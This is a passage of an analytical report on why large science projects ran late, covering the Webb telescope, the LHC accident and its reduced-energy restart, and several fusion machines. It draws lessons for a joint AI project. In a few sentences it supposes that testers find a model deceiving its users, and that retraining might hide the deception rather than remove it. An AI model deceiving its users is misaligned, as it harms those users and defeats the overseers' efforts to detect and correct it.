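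Europe's rocket had a clearer effect on the schedule. Before the 2009 baseline, a late decision to use the Ariane 5 delayed the project by a year. Cooperation caused that delay, though it also gave NASA a free launch. The Ariane became a schedule problem again in 2021. The rocket had accelerated unexpectedly on two flights when its nose cone separated, and GAO reported that NASA officials expected the investigation to push Webb's launch beyond October. Even if the rocket caused all of that last delay, it accounts for only about two of the 90 months.

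NASA also had less control over the Ariane than over a rocket it had bought. In 2018, reviewers suggested that NASA's launch office take the same responsibility for the Ariane as for American launches. NASA agreed with the goal but left ESA accountable, partly because it feared that a poorly focused extra assessment would distract the team.

### The missing money

In 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, asked for an outside review of Webb's rising cost. John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory chaired the Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010), and its other members came from American aerospace companies, laboratories, a university observatory and NASA. The panel judged the engineering commendable and blamed the rising cost on budgeting and management.

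The trouble began in July 2008, when NASA approved a budget that managers had not based on current costs and that left out problems they already knew about. Reserves were below 20 percent in the two most expensive years, although Goddard's standard was 25 percent. NASA believed it had a 70 percent chance of launching by June 2014, but the panel thought it had no chance of meeting that date.

Without reserves, managers paid for problems by postponing other work, as they had on the Space Station. The panel estimated that postponed work typically cost two to three times as much. Suppose managers postpone $40 million of work to pay for a $40 million fault. At double the price, that work costs $80 million the next year. If there is still no reserve, they must postpone another $80 million of work, which costs $160 million the year after.

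The panel thought NASA could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, 15 months late, if it received about $1.4 billion more than planned, including roughly $250 million in each of the next two years. NASA instead moved the launch to October 2018, a delay of 52 months. The causes of the additional 37 months are harder to identify. They include 13 months of funded reserve, and the panel had warned that the date would slip further if the money came late. Missing money and reserves therefore explain at least 15 and perhaps as many as 52 of the 90 months of delay.

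Developing new technology also took a lot of time, but mostly before 2009, so most of that time isn't counted in the 90 months. NASA spent more than $1.5 billion over six years on design and new technology before it approved construction. The panel approved of this and contrasted it with the Hubble telescope, whose builders had developed their technology less thoroughly beforehand. The early work seems to have helped, since the 18 segments of the main mirror, once the project's biggest technical risk, were ready in December 2011, about six weeks early.

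The spacecraft had seemed much easier to build, so managers postponed work on it when money was short. The panel warned that the spacecraft would then have to compensate for design problems in the rest of the observatory. Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator, later told the House science committee that the agency had expected the instruments and optics to be the hard part. The spacecraft and sunshield caused most of the later trouble.

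### Small mistakes and long repairs

GAO audited Webb every year from 2012 at Congress's request. GAO warned in its first audit that problems usually appear when engineers put parts together and test them, and that only about half of the project's 14 months of schedule reserve would be left for the last three rounds of this work. Satnews reported a reserve of almost nine months in December 2015. GAO reported six months a year later, and the project had none left by February 2018.

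NASA then appointed an Independent Review Board under Tom Young, a former director of Goddard and former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta. In a report that NASA (2018) published with its replies, the board recommended a launch in March 2021, 29 months later than planned. The board estimated that the delay would cost about $1 billion by multiplying the 29 months by the project's average spending of $34.7 million a month. Young told Congress that the delay was due to human errors, hidden faults in finished hardware, lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the system's complexity, and he did not list the foreign partners as a cause.

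GAO's 2019 audit attached months to particular problems. The costs below apply the board's monthly figure to them.

| Problem | Months | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loose fasteners on the sunshield's cover | 5.5 | $191 million |
| Slow first folding and unfolding of the sunshield | up to 3 | up to $104 million |
| Leaking thruster valves | 2 | $69 million |
| Tears in the sunshield | 2 | $69 million |
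| Ruined pressure sensors, and difficulties fitting sunshield parts | 1.25 | $43 million |

In April 2018 engineers exposed the spacecraft to the noise of a simulated launch and afterwards found loose sunshield fasteners inside it. Workers had tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the bolt ends, to keep the bolts from snagging the sunshield's thin membrane, but in that position the locking mechanism did not grip properly.

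The valves leaked, probably because technicians had cleaned them with the wrong solvent. Nobody had asked the manufacturer whether the solvent was safe. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Hearing Gives JWST Lots Of Love*, refurbishing the valves took nine months. The launch slipped by only two months, presumably because other work could continue in the meantime. A technician also applied too much voltage to the pressure sensors after wiring a test incorrectly. An inspector should have checked the wiring but took the technician's word for it.

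Errors and their repair account for up to 10.75 months in the table, or just over a third of the 29-month delay. Another third, 9.6 months, was new schedule reserve. The rest includes slow work on the sunshield and other problems that GAO did not quantify. These shares are rough, because some of the faults used up existing reserve before they delayed the launch, and because workmanship was only one cause of the tears. The board's figures imply that the fastener fault alone delayed the launch by about seven months, because the board had 70 percent confidence in a launch by August 2020 without the fault and by March 2021 with it.

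The new launch date, March 2021, also slipped. In 2019 two communications components used up about 17 weeks of schedule reserve, and that October NASA calculated a 12 percent chance of launching on time. It later postponed the launch by seven months, citing technical problems and the pandemic.

Some of Webb's problems resembled ITER's, even though a single government was in charge of Webb. The board found that staff disagreed about who was responsible for the telescope. Some said Goddard's director had to make the mission succeed, while others said the director only had to provide people and buildings. The 2010 panel had already complained of unclear authority. One lead country evidently does not guarantee clear management, so similar confusion at ITER is weaker evidence against multinational governance than it first appears.

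Webb's staff were also under schedule pressure. The board found that 70 percent of the scheduled work assumed a six- or seven-day week, and that the second shift had too few experts. A senior NASA quality specialist told GAO that schedule pressure is a major cause of mistakes, because companies let trusted experts skip the paperwork. Webb's managers did not think this applied to their project, but from July 2017 to March 2018 it completed only about half its scheduled tasks, and the board saw signs of exhaustion and low morale. Staff on a late project may therefore have less time to be careful than staff on one that is on schedule. Safety testers on a joint AI project that fell behind schedule could face the same pressure.

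### Rework and added reliability

The benefit of the delay depends on whether the time went into rework, which returns hardware to the condition it should already have been in, or into added reliability, which makes it better than originally planned. The thruster valves are a clear case of rework, since after nine months NASA had roughly the valves it would have had if the technicians had used the right solvent.

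An AI project could lose time in both ways. If a fault ruins a training run and engineers spend two months repeating it, everyone gets the same model two months later. If testers find that the model deceives its users and developers spend two months fixing the problem, the delay results in a better model.

On an optimistic reading, the years of testing during Webb's delay made success likely. Engineers did improve the telescope in that time. They added guards to stop the sunshield's cables from snagging and bumpers to protect its structure during launch. In January 2021 they repaired several small tears and patched places that were likely to wear. While one team repaired the sunshield's cover, another worked on the frill, a strip of blankets around the main mirror that blocks stray light. Modelling and inspections had shown that most of the frill's sections would shrink too tightly in the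 cold and pull on the outer mirrors, which could have blurred the images, so engineers loosened the connections. This work probably added no delay because the launch was already waiting for the cover.

The pessimistic reading, which the budget supports, is that the project spent most of the delay finishing postponed work and repairing its own mistakes. Of the $828 million that NASA added in 2018, it set aside about $61 million, roughly 7 percent, for the board's recommendations and for measures to improve the odds of success. Most of the rest paid people to stay on the project for longer. Spending is an imperfect measure of how much safer the delay made Webb, since a cheap guard on a cable could save the whole mission.

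Some of the extra checking found little. On the board's advice, NASA and Northrop Grumman audited designs and hardware for hidden faults. The first phase found no major design problem and nothing to rebuild. Another audit examined 501 bolts that did not meet specifications, and strength tests showed that they could stay. These results gave NASA more confidence but did not change the telescope.

More testing time would not necessarily have helped. In 2010 a separate team of test experts proposed cutting the cold tests at Goddard from 14 months to 10, and those in Houston from 167 days to 90. They expected slightly less accurate predictions of Webb's performance and no predictable loss of science. They thought the order of the tests mattered at least as much as their length, and wanted to find serious problems earlier, while there was still time for a second round of tests.

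The loose fasteners fit both readings. The repair was rework, because the nuts should have locked in the first place. But finding the fault may have saved the mission, since loose hardware near a folded membrane could have stopped the sunshield from opening. NASA could have found the fault without a delay, because the noise test was a normal part of preparing a spacecraft for launch, but fixing it took a delay and a willingness to stop.

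### What one successful flight can prove

Webb was too large to unfold in a chamber that reproduced the conditions of space. Engineers tested parts of it in such chambers, unfolded larger sections at room temperature and relied on calculations for the rest. Young told Congress that about 307 items had no backup and that each had to work for the spacecraft and sunshield to deploy. The rover that landed on Mars in 2012 had 72 such single points of failure. NASA prepared 207 contingency plans and, on the board's advice, put one manager in charge of everything between launch and the start of observations.

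In the two weeks after launch, Webb unfolded its sunshield and mirrors successfully. NASA released its first full-colour images in July 2022.

A simple calculation shows why reliability mattered so much. Suppose each of the 307 items works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is then

0.999^307 ≈ 0.74

If testing raises the reliability of each item to 99.99 percent, the chance of complete success rises to about 97 percent. The chance of failure falls from one in four to one in thirty-three, even though the improvement in any single part is too small to notice.

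The successful flight proves little about the testing, partly because there was no 2018 launch to compare it with. A single success is also weak evidence. Using the same numbers, someone who first thought Webb's chance of success was equally likely to be 74 percent or 97 percent should, after one success, put the probability of the higher figure at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.74), or about 57 percent. The change is small because a success was likely either way. A failure would have told them much more, raising the probability of the lower figure to about 90 percent.

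Faults that would probably have reached space if the telescope had launched on schedule are better evidence that the delay helped. The fastener problem isn't such a fault if the test that exposed it would have happened anyway. Two problems that engineers were still solving after October 2018, the previous launch date, are stronger candidates.

One problem involved a device that held the folded sunshield in place and had to release it in space. In a test, the backup side of its release mechanism failed to open. Northrop Grumman redesigned the mechanism with thicker wire and was installing the new version in early 2021. The old design would not necessarily have ended the mission, since the main side might still have worked in flight, but it would have left less protection against a second failure.

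The other problem was air trapped inside the folded sunshield. When the rocket's nose cone opened in space, the pressure around the sunshield would drop suddenly, and the trapped air could overstress the membrane. In March 2019 GAO reported that engineers still had no final solution. Europe and NASA then modified the nose cone to let air out more reliably and tested the changes on an Ariane flight in August 2020. The changes lowered the pressure by only about half as much as they wanted. NASA's engineers recalculated, found that the sunshield could withstand more than they had assumed, and strengthened one of its five layers with patches.

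Webb could not have benefited from that flight if it had launched in 2018. Engineers might have noticed the problem sooner with a launch approaching, and their later calculations suggest that an unmodified sunshield would have had a fair chance of surviving. Still, this is the strongest argument for the delay, because the extra time brought new data from a launch and led to changes in both the rocket and the telescope. The delay was useful here because the sunshield already existed, engineers knew what to check, and NASA was willing to wait for the answer.

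## The 2008 collider accident and the reduced-energy restart

NASA had to get Webb right before launch because nobody could repair it afterwards. CERN had more options with the Large Hadron Collider, which can run below its full energy and is in a tunnel that engineers can enter. After an accident in September 2008, CERN repaired the damage, ran the collider at about half energy for almost three years, and then stopped it for a much longer repair.

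### The accident

The collider sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre ring. Superconducting magnets steer the beams. The magnets carry large currents without resistance as long as liquid helium keeps them at about −271 °C. CERN designed each beam for 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV). More energetic protons are harder to steer, so the current the magnets can safely carry limits the beam energy.

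Nine days after the first beams circulated, engineers were using a pause in operations to finish testing the magnets in the last of the ring's eight sectors. They were aiming for 9,300 amperes, about 10 percent more than 5 TeV beams need, according to *Seeking the Higgs boson* by Steve Myers, then CERN's incoming director for accelerators. At 8,700 amperes, one of the roughly 10,000 joints that carry current between the magnets failed.

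CERN (2008) reconstructed what happened next. Within a second the voltage had reached 1 volt and the power supply had cut out, but the magnets still stored a great deal of energy. An electric arc burned through the vessel that held the helium. Helium poured into the vacuum that insulates the magnets, at about 20 kilograms a second (Strait, 2009, *Risk Analysis for the Different Consolidation Proposals*). Relief valves opened but were too small for the flow. The pressure pushed some magnets so hard that they broke their anchors in the concrete floor and moved, damaging their neighbours. Soot and scraps of insulation spread through the beam pipes.

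CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) lists 53 magnets for removal, including 39 of the 15-metre dipoles that bend the beams. Crews also had to clean 4 kilometres of beam pipe. Physics Today's *Large Hadron Collider to start up in three weeks* (2009) put the damage at more than $50 million. Beams circulated again on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the accident.

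The arc destroyed the joint, so nobody can be sure what was wrong with it, but CERN's inquiry concluded that it had no solder. Myers suspects that an evacuation alarm sent the technicians to the surface and that they skipped the joint when they came back, although four people signed it off.

In a later talk, Myers (2010), in *LHC Status*, gave the joint's resistance as 220 billionths of an ohm. That is enough to work out roughly how much heat it produced, and the voltage across it, just before it failed:

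heat = current² × resistance = 8,700² × 0.00000022 ≈ 17 watts

voltage = current × resistance = 8,700 × 0.00000022 ≈ 0.002 volts

Seventeen watts, less than many light bulbs use, can stop a cable from superconducting when the cable is only two degrees above absolute zero. The protection system triggered only at 1 volt, about 500 times the voltage across the bad joint, so it did not react until the joint was already failing. The replacement system triggers at 0.0003 volts, which this joint would have reached at about 1,400 amperes. Myers (2009), in *Summary of Chamonix 09*, concluded that the new system would have prevented the accident. He later explained that electronics were not good enough to build it when CERN designed the collider.

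### A second weakness in the joints

Engineers checked the rest of the ring for joints like the one that had failed and repaired the few bad connections they found. Bordry (2010) recalled that in April 2009 they discovered a different way for a joint to fail.

Copper surrounds each superconducting cable as a safeguard. If part of the cable warms up and stops superconducting, which engineers call a quench, the copper has to carry the current for the roughly 50 seconds it takes to drain the magnets. A joint with a gap in its copper can work perfectly in normal operation, but during a quench the current has to cross the gap through the cable alone, and the cable can then overheat and start another arc.

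Myers reports that about 15 percent of the copper connections had five or six times the resistance they should have had. Lucio Rossi of CERN, quoted in Physics World, found the defect worrying because it was spread around the machine. Replacing one sector's magnets would therefore not remove it.

Lower energy reduces this danger because heat is proportional to the square of the current. The magnets need half as much current for 3.5 TeV beams as for 7 TeV beams, so a bad connection with the same resistance produces a quarter of the heat.

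The unplanned shutdown was useful. CERN had intended to run at 5 TeV, and without the months of extra testing, it might not have discovered the problem with the copper until a second accident.

### Who chose half energy, and why

Before CERN's directorate made its main decisions, engineers and physicists compared the options at annual workshops, most of them in Chamonix, France. In February 2009 the main disagreement was over when to install large new relief valves. Engineers could install them in four of the collider's eight sectors that year and the other four later, or keep the collider shut until all eight had them.

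Jim Strait of Fermilab, CERN's American competitor, analysed the risks. He pointed out that the valves would limit the damage from an arc but would not make one less likely. Waiting for them would also mean that other problems with the machine could not be discovered until 2010. He thought the benefits of running in 2009 far outweighed the risks.

Strait wanted engineers to repair any bad joint they found between magnets rather than run with it. The repair would take about four months, but an arc there could stop the collider for six to eight months and would destroy the evidence of what might be a systematic fault. He saw little benefit in replacing a magnet that had a bad internal joint before it failed, because that would also take about four months, and replacing it after an arc would not take much longer.

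The workshop reached no consensus on the valves, and the directorate decided immediately afterwards to start with four sectors. Myers also proposed running through the following winter, when CERN normally shuts its accelerators because electricity is expensive. That would cost about €8 million more and gain 20 weeks of physics.

The discovery of the copper defect made the planned 5 TeV look less safe. In August 2009, CERN's director-general, Rolf Heuer, announced that the collider would start at 3.5 TeV and later move towards 5 TeV (*CERN's LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run*, 2009). *LHC First Run Parameters* (Hewett, 2009) reproduces his message to physicists, in which he said that the experiment teams, the machine's engineers and the management had agreed on this at a meeting.

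The January 2010 workshop dropped the plan to raise the energy to 5 TeV. *Chamonix'10 Summary* (Myers and Zimmermann, 2010) describes two options. CERN could run at 3.5 TeV until it had collected a set amount of data or reached a final date, then repair every joint to allow running at 7 TeV. It could instead stop later in 2010, repair only the worst joints, run at 5 TeV in 2011 and leave the full repair until much later.

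Engineers doing the partial repair might miss a dangerous joint. At 5 TeV, a joint between dipoles was safe only if its extra resistance was below about 43 millionths of an ohm, which was close to the smallest value they could reliably measure at room temperature. The partial repair might also take as long as the full one, and would expose workers to more radiation. The participants unanimously preferred to run at 3.5 TeV and then repair everything. Myers announced the plan within a week in *Outcome from Chamonix* (2010).

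A year later CERN considered raising the beam energy to 4 TeV. *CERN's Outcome of Chamonix, MAC, Directorate* (2011) estimated that the higher energy would improve the search for the Higgs boson by about 30 percent. (The Higgs boson was the last undiscovered particle in the standard model, the main theory of particle physics.) But a burnt joint would stop the collider for 8 to 12 months and severely damage CERN's reputation. The directorate kept the energy at 3.5 TeV.

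The risk of losing time does not by itself justify the decision against the higher energy. A 30 percent gain over a ten-month run is equivalent to about three more months of running. If an accident would have stopped the collider for 8 to 12 months, the higher energy would have saved time on average unless it raised the probability of an accident by at least 25 to 38 percentage points, and CERN called that probability low. CERN must have given a lot of weight to its reputation. Myers thought another major accident could have been the end of CERN.

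### What caution cost

The same meeting postponed the long repair by a year. CERN (2011) explained that the 2011 data might contain hints of new physics but that a discovery would need more data. The first signs of the Higgs boson appeared that December. In 2012 CERN raised the energy to 4 TeV, and on 4 July it announced the discovery.

CERN would probably have taken longer to find the Higgs boson if it had repaired everything before running the collider. CERN's *3rd report from the LHC performance workshop* (2012) put the length of the repair at about 20 months. Even if the new joints had been ready at the beginning of 2010, a repair started then would have lasted until autumn 2011. If CERN had kept to its 2010 plan and stopped the collider at the end of 2011, it would have had only hints of the Higgs boson until the restart.

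Caution delayed the search for heavier particles much more. The long repair began in February 2013, and collisions for physics were due in spring 2015, more than six years after the first beams. Engineers had to open every connection between the main magnets and replace or reinforce more than 10,000 joints. CERN then planned to run at 6.5 TeV rather than 7 because of how the magnets behave at high currents.

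CERN also relaxed its precautions before it had repaired the joints. Myers explains that a new risk analysis allowed 4 TeV because the collider had run for two years without a quench. This was evidence that quenches, the events most likely to expose a bad joint, were rare, but the joints were no better.

One could object that CERN was lucky with the mass of the Higgs boson. The particle weighs about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), or 0.125 TeV, while the collisions had a total energy of 7 or 8 TeV. A much heavier particle might have been out of reach until 2015. Before the 2011 run, CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said that the discovery depended on nature being kind.

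But physicists had good reason to expect a light Higgs boson. In 2009 they thought its mass was probably between 114 and 185 GeV, and half energy was enough to produce it anywhere in that range. The collider would produce fewer Higgs bosons at lower energy, but CERN could partly compensate by running it for longer. The physicist Sean Carroll explained on his blog, Preposterous Universe, that the mass also affected how easily physicists could distinguish the particle from ordinary collisions. So CERN was somewhat lucky with the Higgs boson, but it would have needed far more luck to find something outside the standard model, and by 2013 it had not found anything.

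### The Tevatron as a rival

CERN had a competitor in Fermilab's Tevatron, near Chicago. The Tevatron collided protons with antiprotons at about 1 TeV per beam and was working well while CERN's larger collider was under repair. In February 2009, BBC News' *Race for 'God particle' heats up* reported Fermilab's estimate that its chance of finding the Higgs boson first was between 50 and 96 percent. Lyn Evans, who led CERN's project, admitted that CERN might lose the discovery because of the accident.

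A chart in Symmetry's *Hunt for the Higgs kicking into high gear* (2009) gave a more modest estimate. If the Tevatron ran through 2011, its chance of finding evidence of the Higgs boson would be above 30 percent for most of the likely masses. Evidence here means a three-sigma signal, which background alone would produce about once in 740 tries. Physicists require five sigma for a discovery, or about one in 3.5 million.

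The Tevatron was most sensitive to a fairly heavy Higgs boson. By March 2009 its teams had ruled out masses between 160 and 170 GeV, according to Science News' *Elusive Higgs particle has fewer hideouts*. If the particle's mass had been in that range, Fermilab might have found strong evidence of it while CERN was still replacing magnets, so the actual mass helped CERN find it first.

*Panel urges reprieve for the Tevatron*, in Physics Today, reports that an American advisory panel recommended running the Tevatron for three more years, partly because CERN's collider would be shut for 15 months for repairs. The panel expected at least three-sigma sensitivity across the remaining possible Higgs masses by the end of 2014. But the extension needed an extra $35 million a year, and the Tevatron made its last collisions on 30 September 2011 (Conway 2012, in *Final Word from the Tevatron on the Higgs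 Hunt*). Even with the extension, Fermilab had expected only evidence of the Higgs by the end of 2014, more than two years after CERN discovered it.

Competition still influenced CERN's plans. Myers and Zimmermann record that the data target for the 3.5 TeV run, one inverse femtobarn, would make the collider "more than competitive" with the Tevatron. Inverse femtobarns measure how many collisions the detectors record. The Tevatron finished with about ten inverse femtobarns, but CERN's higher energy made a smaller sample equally useful.

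CERN lost little by being cautious, mainly because its collider at half energy was still about 3.5 times as powerful as Fermilab's. If Fermilab had owned a machine that could run at 7 TeV per beam, CERN could easily have lost the discovery by limiting its own beams to 3.5 TeV, and CERN's directors would have had a stronger reason to risk running at 5 TeV. A joint AI project with rivals close behind would face similar pressure to take risks.

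### Deliberate and incidental delay

CERN's energy limit and long repair were deliberate delays. Its managers accepted slower progress because of a specific hazard, and they said which repair would let the collider run at higher energy. A delay is incidental when nobody chooses it for such a reason. ITER's members, for example, spent about 18 months deadlocked over a site, and engineers learned nothing from the deadlock about making the reactor safer.

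Whether a delay is incidental or deliberate depends on why it happens, not on whether anyone benefits from it. The shutdown after the accident was incidental, but it gave engineers time to discover the copper defect. Similarly, a deliberate delay can be wasted if nobody does the repair.

CERN was able to stop the collider despite its multinational governance. It had 20 member states in 2011, but its managers could settle the energy and the repair schedule without asking each government to agree. They also had the money for the copper repair, which CERN would pay for from its existing budget, according to The Independent's *Hadron Collider to be closed amid fears of a very big bang*. The member states still had some involvement, since the president of the CERN Council attended the 2010 workshop, the first president to do so. But the decision needed no treaty negotiation, and each year it took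 days rather than months.

A joint AI project could give its managers similar authority to stop training when testers found a dangerous fault, but deciding when to restart would be harder than it was at CERN. CERN's engineers could calculate how much resistance was safe at each energy, and they knew that a copper bridge across each joint would solve the problem. If testers found that a model was deceiving its users, nobody could yet calculate how much larger a model would be safe to train, or be sure that a change in training had removed the deception rather than hidden it. The members might then disagree about whether the repair had worked, and a long negotiation could delay the restart.

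## Multinational governance or technical novelty

Governments seldom share a project that one of them could comfortably build alone. When European ministers set up the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment, in 1978, they reasoned that its scale, complexity and cost made a joint effort necessary (JET Joint Undertaking, *Annual Report 1979*, 1980). The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought European countries collaborated so much largely because they had little choice (*International Partnerships in Large Science Projects*, 1995).

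Governments are more likely to share large and novel projects, which also tend to run late whoever is in charge of them. Shared projects would therefore be later than national ones on average even if sharing caused no delay. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, the project's difficulty, affects both whether governments share it and how late it is.

Suppose there are ten ordinary projects that each finish one year late and ten very hard ones that each finish five years late, and governance makes no difference to either kind. Governments share two of the ordinary projects and eight of the hard ones. The average delays are then

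shared projects: (2 × 1 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 4.2 years

national projects: (8 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 1.8 years

Sharing a project adds no delay when hard projects are compared with other hard projects, so the 2.4-year difference between these averages is due to difficulty.

### Projects missing from the record

Comparisons are also skewed because they leave out cancelled projects, such as America's Superconducting Super Collider, but include ITER, which is protected by its treaty. Estimates of the collider's cost ranged from $8 billion to $11 billion. In its most expensive year it would have needed nearly $1 billion on top of the $600 million the United States was already spending on high-energy physics. The government looked for foreign partners only after making the main scientific and engineering decisions, and had trouble finding any. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a principal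 reason for the cancellation.

A failed partnership can appear in the statistics as a late national project. In the 1980s Britain planned a new frigate with seven NATO allies, who gave up in 1989. It worked on another design with France and Italy from 1992 until it left that project in 1999. British ministers approved a national ship, the Type 45 destroyer, in 2000, and it entered service in July 2010, 32 months late. A list of national projects would include the 32-month delay but not the decade Britain had already lost in the two partnerships.

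### Near-identical projects under different governance

A fair test would have a national and a multinational organisation build the same machine with the same budget, experience and starting date. Both would have to be equally honest in setting their schedules, because delay depends on the promised date as well as on how long the work takes. Someone would also need to repeat the test many times, choosing at random which projects to make multinational.

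The production of a rocket launcher, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, came close to a single round of this test. The United States built it on its own production line, while four European countries shared a second line. According to *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a study by Britain's National Audit Office, the two lines started with similar unit costs. Europe made the launchers more cheaply, and the United States made the rockets more cheaply. The American line later gained a cost advantage by selling to 11 other countries, while the European line found no outside buyers. At least at first, then, four governments could make a proven weapon about as cheaply as one. But the comparison covers cost rather than delay, and the difficult design work was already over.

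In the early 1990s the United States, Japan and a group of European countries were each building a similar, powerful X-ray source, at a cost of between $800 million and $1 billion. By July 1995 the shared European machine was open, while the Americans expected to finish theirs in 1996 and the Japanese in 1998. These dates show that a dozen governments could keep up with one once they had agreed to build, though not who built fastest, because the three teams started at different times. But the Europeans had taken almost two decades to discuss, plan and complete their machine.

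### The fusion machines

Fusion allows a longer comparison, because several countries and groups of countries have built large machines that confine hot gas with magnets. JET is the strongest evidence against blaming ITER's delays on the number of its members. Eleven European countries and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, built JET at Culham in England, and its designers expected it to outperform every other tokamak. Construction began in June 1978 and was planned to take five years. The machine produced its first plasma on 25 June 1983.

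JET's managers met their original target date rather than a revised one. Their first spending plan ended in 1983, and the 1979 annual report already gave that year for the start of operation. In March 1983, Europhysics News (1983) reported that construction had closely followed the schedule and that first plasma was due that summer. In April 1984, a British minister told Parliament that construction had finished on schedule and very close to budget (Hansard, 1984). The members raised the budget from 184.6 million to about 201 million European units of account, but only to cover two years of inflation.

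JET's members agreed to put the money and staff under a single management with full responsibility for the project. Euratom paid 80 percent of the cost, the British atomic energy authority 10 percent and the other members the rest. JET placed the contracts itself. For large contracts, members nominated the firms that could bid, and a committee of members approved the winner. By the end of 1979 British firms had won 55 percent of the contracts by value, partly because much of the early work was construction on the site. ITER's members, who divided the components among themselves in advance, would have found such an uneven split hard to accept.

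The members also let JET spend money when it was most useful. In 1979 its council proposed speeding up construction by placing 58 million units of contracts in 1980 instead of 48 million, and correspondingly less in the next two years. The Space Station's managers could not do this under their flat annual spending limit, so they postponed work instead.

JET still had some of the usual problems of a multinational project. It had to recruit through the members' fusion laboratories, whose technicians and programmers found JET's terms unattractive. At the end of 1979 it had filled only 222 of its 275 posts. British and Euratom staff worked under different employment conditions. These problems resemble ITER's disputes over jobs, but they did not delay first plasma.

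JET's punctuality is limited evidence. Its magnets were ordinary copper, and the main set weighed 384 tonnes, compared with more than 6,000 tonnes for ITER's largest superconducting system. First plasma was also a modest milestone, since JET needed more money and stronger power supplies to reach its full performance. The five years also exclude the members' long discussions about where to build it. Even so, Europe's JET reached first plasma only six months after an American machine of the same generation, Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which did so on 24 December 1982, according to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

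Wendelstein 7-X, at Greifswald in Germany, is nearly the opposite of JET. It is a stellarator, which confines the gas with intricately twisted magnets instead of relying on a current through the gas, as a tokamak does. It belongs to Germany's national programme, although Euratom paid almost 30 percent of the cost, according to Science|Business' *Nuclear fusion research powers ahead with switch-on of new €1B German reactor* (2014). The project began in 1996 and was due to finish in 2006. Commissioning started in May 2014, according to *Project Management Lessons Learned from Building the Wendelstein 7-X Stellerator Fusion Research* (Freire-Gormaly, Gittens and Zhang, 2015).

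The German delay had mainly technical causes. After the project had placed its manufacturing contracts, more thorough calculations showed that several structural parts had to be stronger. Some of the twisted magnet coils then failed tests of their electrical insulation, and the repairs considerably delayed the start of assembly. The planned completion date moved to 2010, then 2012, then 2014. *Lessons learned from W7-X*, a set of slides by Bosch, puts the rise in total cost at 92 percent. Investment rose by 55 percent and operating costs by 150 percent, so much of the extra money probably went on running the organisation for longer.

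Germany's project also recovered in the way ITER now hopes to. In 2008 its scientific director, Thomas Klinger, reported that assembly was on track to finish in mid-2014, and the team met that date. By 2008 the team had already found the worst faults in its coils and had a schedule based on that experience.

| Machine | Governance | What was new | Planned construction | Actual or expected construction | Slippage as a share of the plan |
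|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET | 11 countries and Euratom, common budget, one management | Size and power | 5 years, 1978 to 1983 | 5 years | none |
| Wendelstein 7-X | Germany, with Euratom money | Twisted superconducting magnets | 10 years, 1996 to 2006 | 18 years, to 2014 | 80 percent |
| ITER | Seven members, mostly contributing components | Magnets and vessel on the scale of a power reactor | 10 years, 2006 to 2016 | 28 years, to 2034 | 180 percent |

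Two other machines are harder to place in the table. The United States cancelled NCSX, a smaller stellarator at Princeton, in 2008, after its expected cost had risen and its completion date had slipped. This national project was in serious trouble, but because it was cancelled, it has no final delay to count. Europe and Japan agreed in 2007 to build JT-60SA, a superconducting tokamak in Japan, largely from components that each side supplied. It produced its first plasma in October 2023, years late, after an electrical fault in 2021 had stopped commissioning. The two partners divided the work much as ITER's members do, but the fault was technical, and Germany had met the same kind of fault in its own coils.

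Among these machines, the novelty of the magnets predicts delay better than the number of countries does. Eleven countries shared JET, which was on time, while a mainly German machine was eight years late. American projects outside magnetic fusion fit the same pattern. The United States alone built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California for fusion experiments, and finished it in 2009, about six years late. The Webb telescope was delayed even longer, and its foreign partners caused little of that delay.

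ITER's governance may still have contributed to its delay. Wendelstein 7-X gives a rough idea of how late a novel superconducting machine can be under one government. If ITER had overrun its ten-year plan by the same 80 percent, it would have been eight years late instead of 18. Another three years came from its managers' decision to promise 2016 when their staff's estimates pointed to 2019. The remaining seven years, 39 percent of the total, are an upper estimate of the delay that having seven members caused during construction, because they also include the effects of ITER's greater size, the pandemic and the nuclear regulator. The estimate could still be too low, because the members' politics helped to produce the unrealistic date and a harder machine may have meant more work for bad governance to delay.

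### How partners slow a project, and how they help

The Office of Technology Assessment set out arguments for and against international collaboration. Partners share costs and risks and bring in expertise that one country may lack. Funding can also be more secure, because a government finds it harder to abandon a project that matters to its allies. But a joint project may cost more in total than a national one and needs elaborate management. ITER's early engineers, for instance, worked at three separate sites in the United States, Japan and Germany. Each partner's funding also depends on its own politics, and European and Japanese officials told the Office that they doubted the reliability of the United States in particular.

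One argument against collaboration is that partners who must reach consensus will settle for cautious designs. The Office reported this worry, and critics said the same of ITER. As far as delay is concerned, though, this counts in favor of collaboration, because a cautious design should be quicker to build than an ambitious one. Partners also don't always choose caution, since CERN's members approved a collider that depended on extremely ambitious magnets.

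British experience with jointly developed weapons shows how partners' decisions can delay a project. In 1993 Germany cut its order for a radar called COBRA from 28 systems to five. This raised the cost of each system by 25 percent, more than any of the partners could afford. Negotiating a cheaper programme and getting every country to approve it took 42 months. France and then Germany withdrew from buying an anti-tank mine they were developing with Britain, which delayed the mine by 18 months. The Medium Range TRIGAT missile programme lost two years because the partners had underestimated how long it would take to agree on the next phase.

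Partners who take time to agree at the start may avoid worse trouble later. The countries behind the Eurofighter combat aircraft spent a year agreeing how it should perform, and three more deciding which parts could use existing designs and which needed new development. The partners in the NATO frigate project set aside no time for that second stage, and their cooperation collapsed when fundamental differences emerged. If the Eurofighter schedule allowed for those four years, they would not count as slippage, even though a single country might have needed much less time.

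The auditors also found five cases in which Britain had estimated the development cost of both a joint and a national version. The joint version would cost 141 and 143 percent as much as the national one in the two projects with two partners, 161 and 179 percent in the two with three, and 196 percent in Eurofighter, which had four. Sharing was still attractive, because each of two equal partners would pay about 71 percent of the national cost and each of four about 49 percent. Nobody built the national versions, so their estimates may have been too low. Higher cost also doesn't have to mean more time, since partners who duplicate each other's work can do it simultaneously.

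### Larger samples

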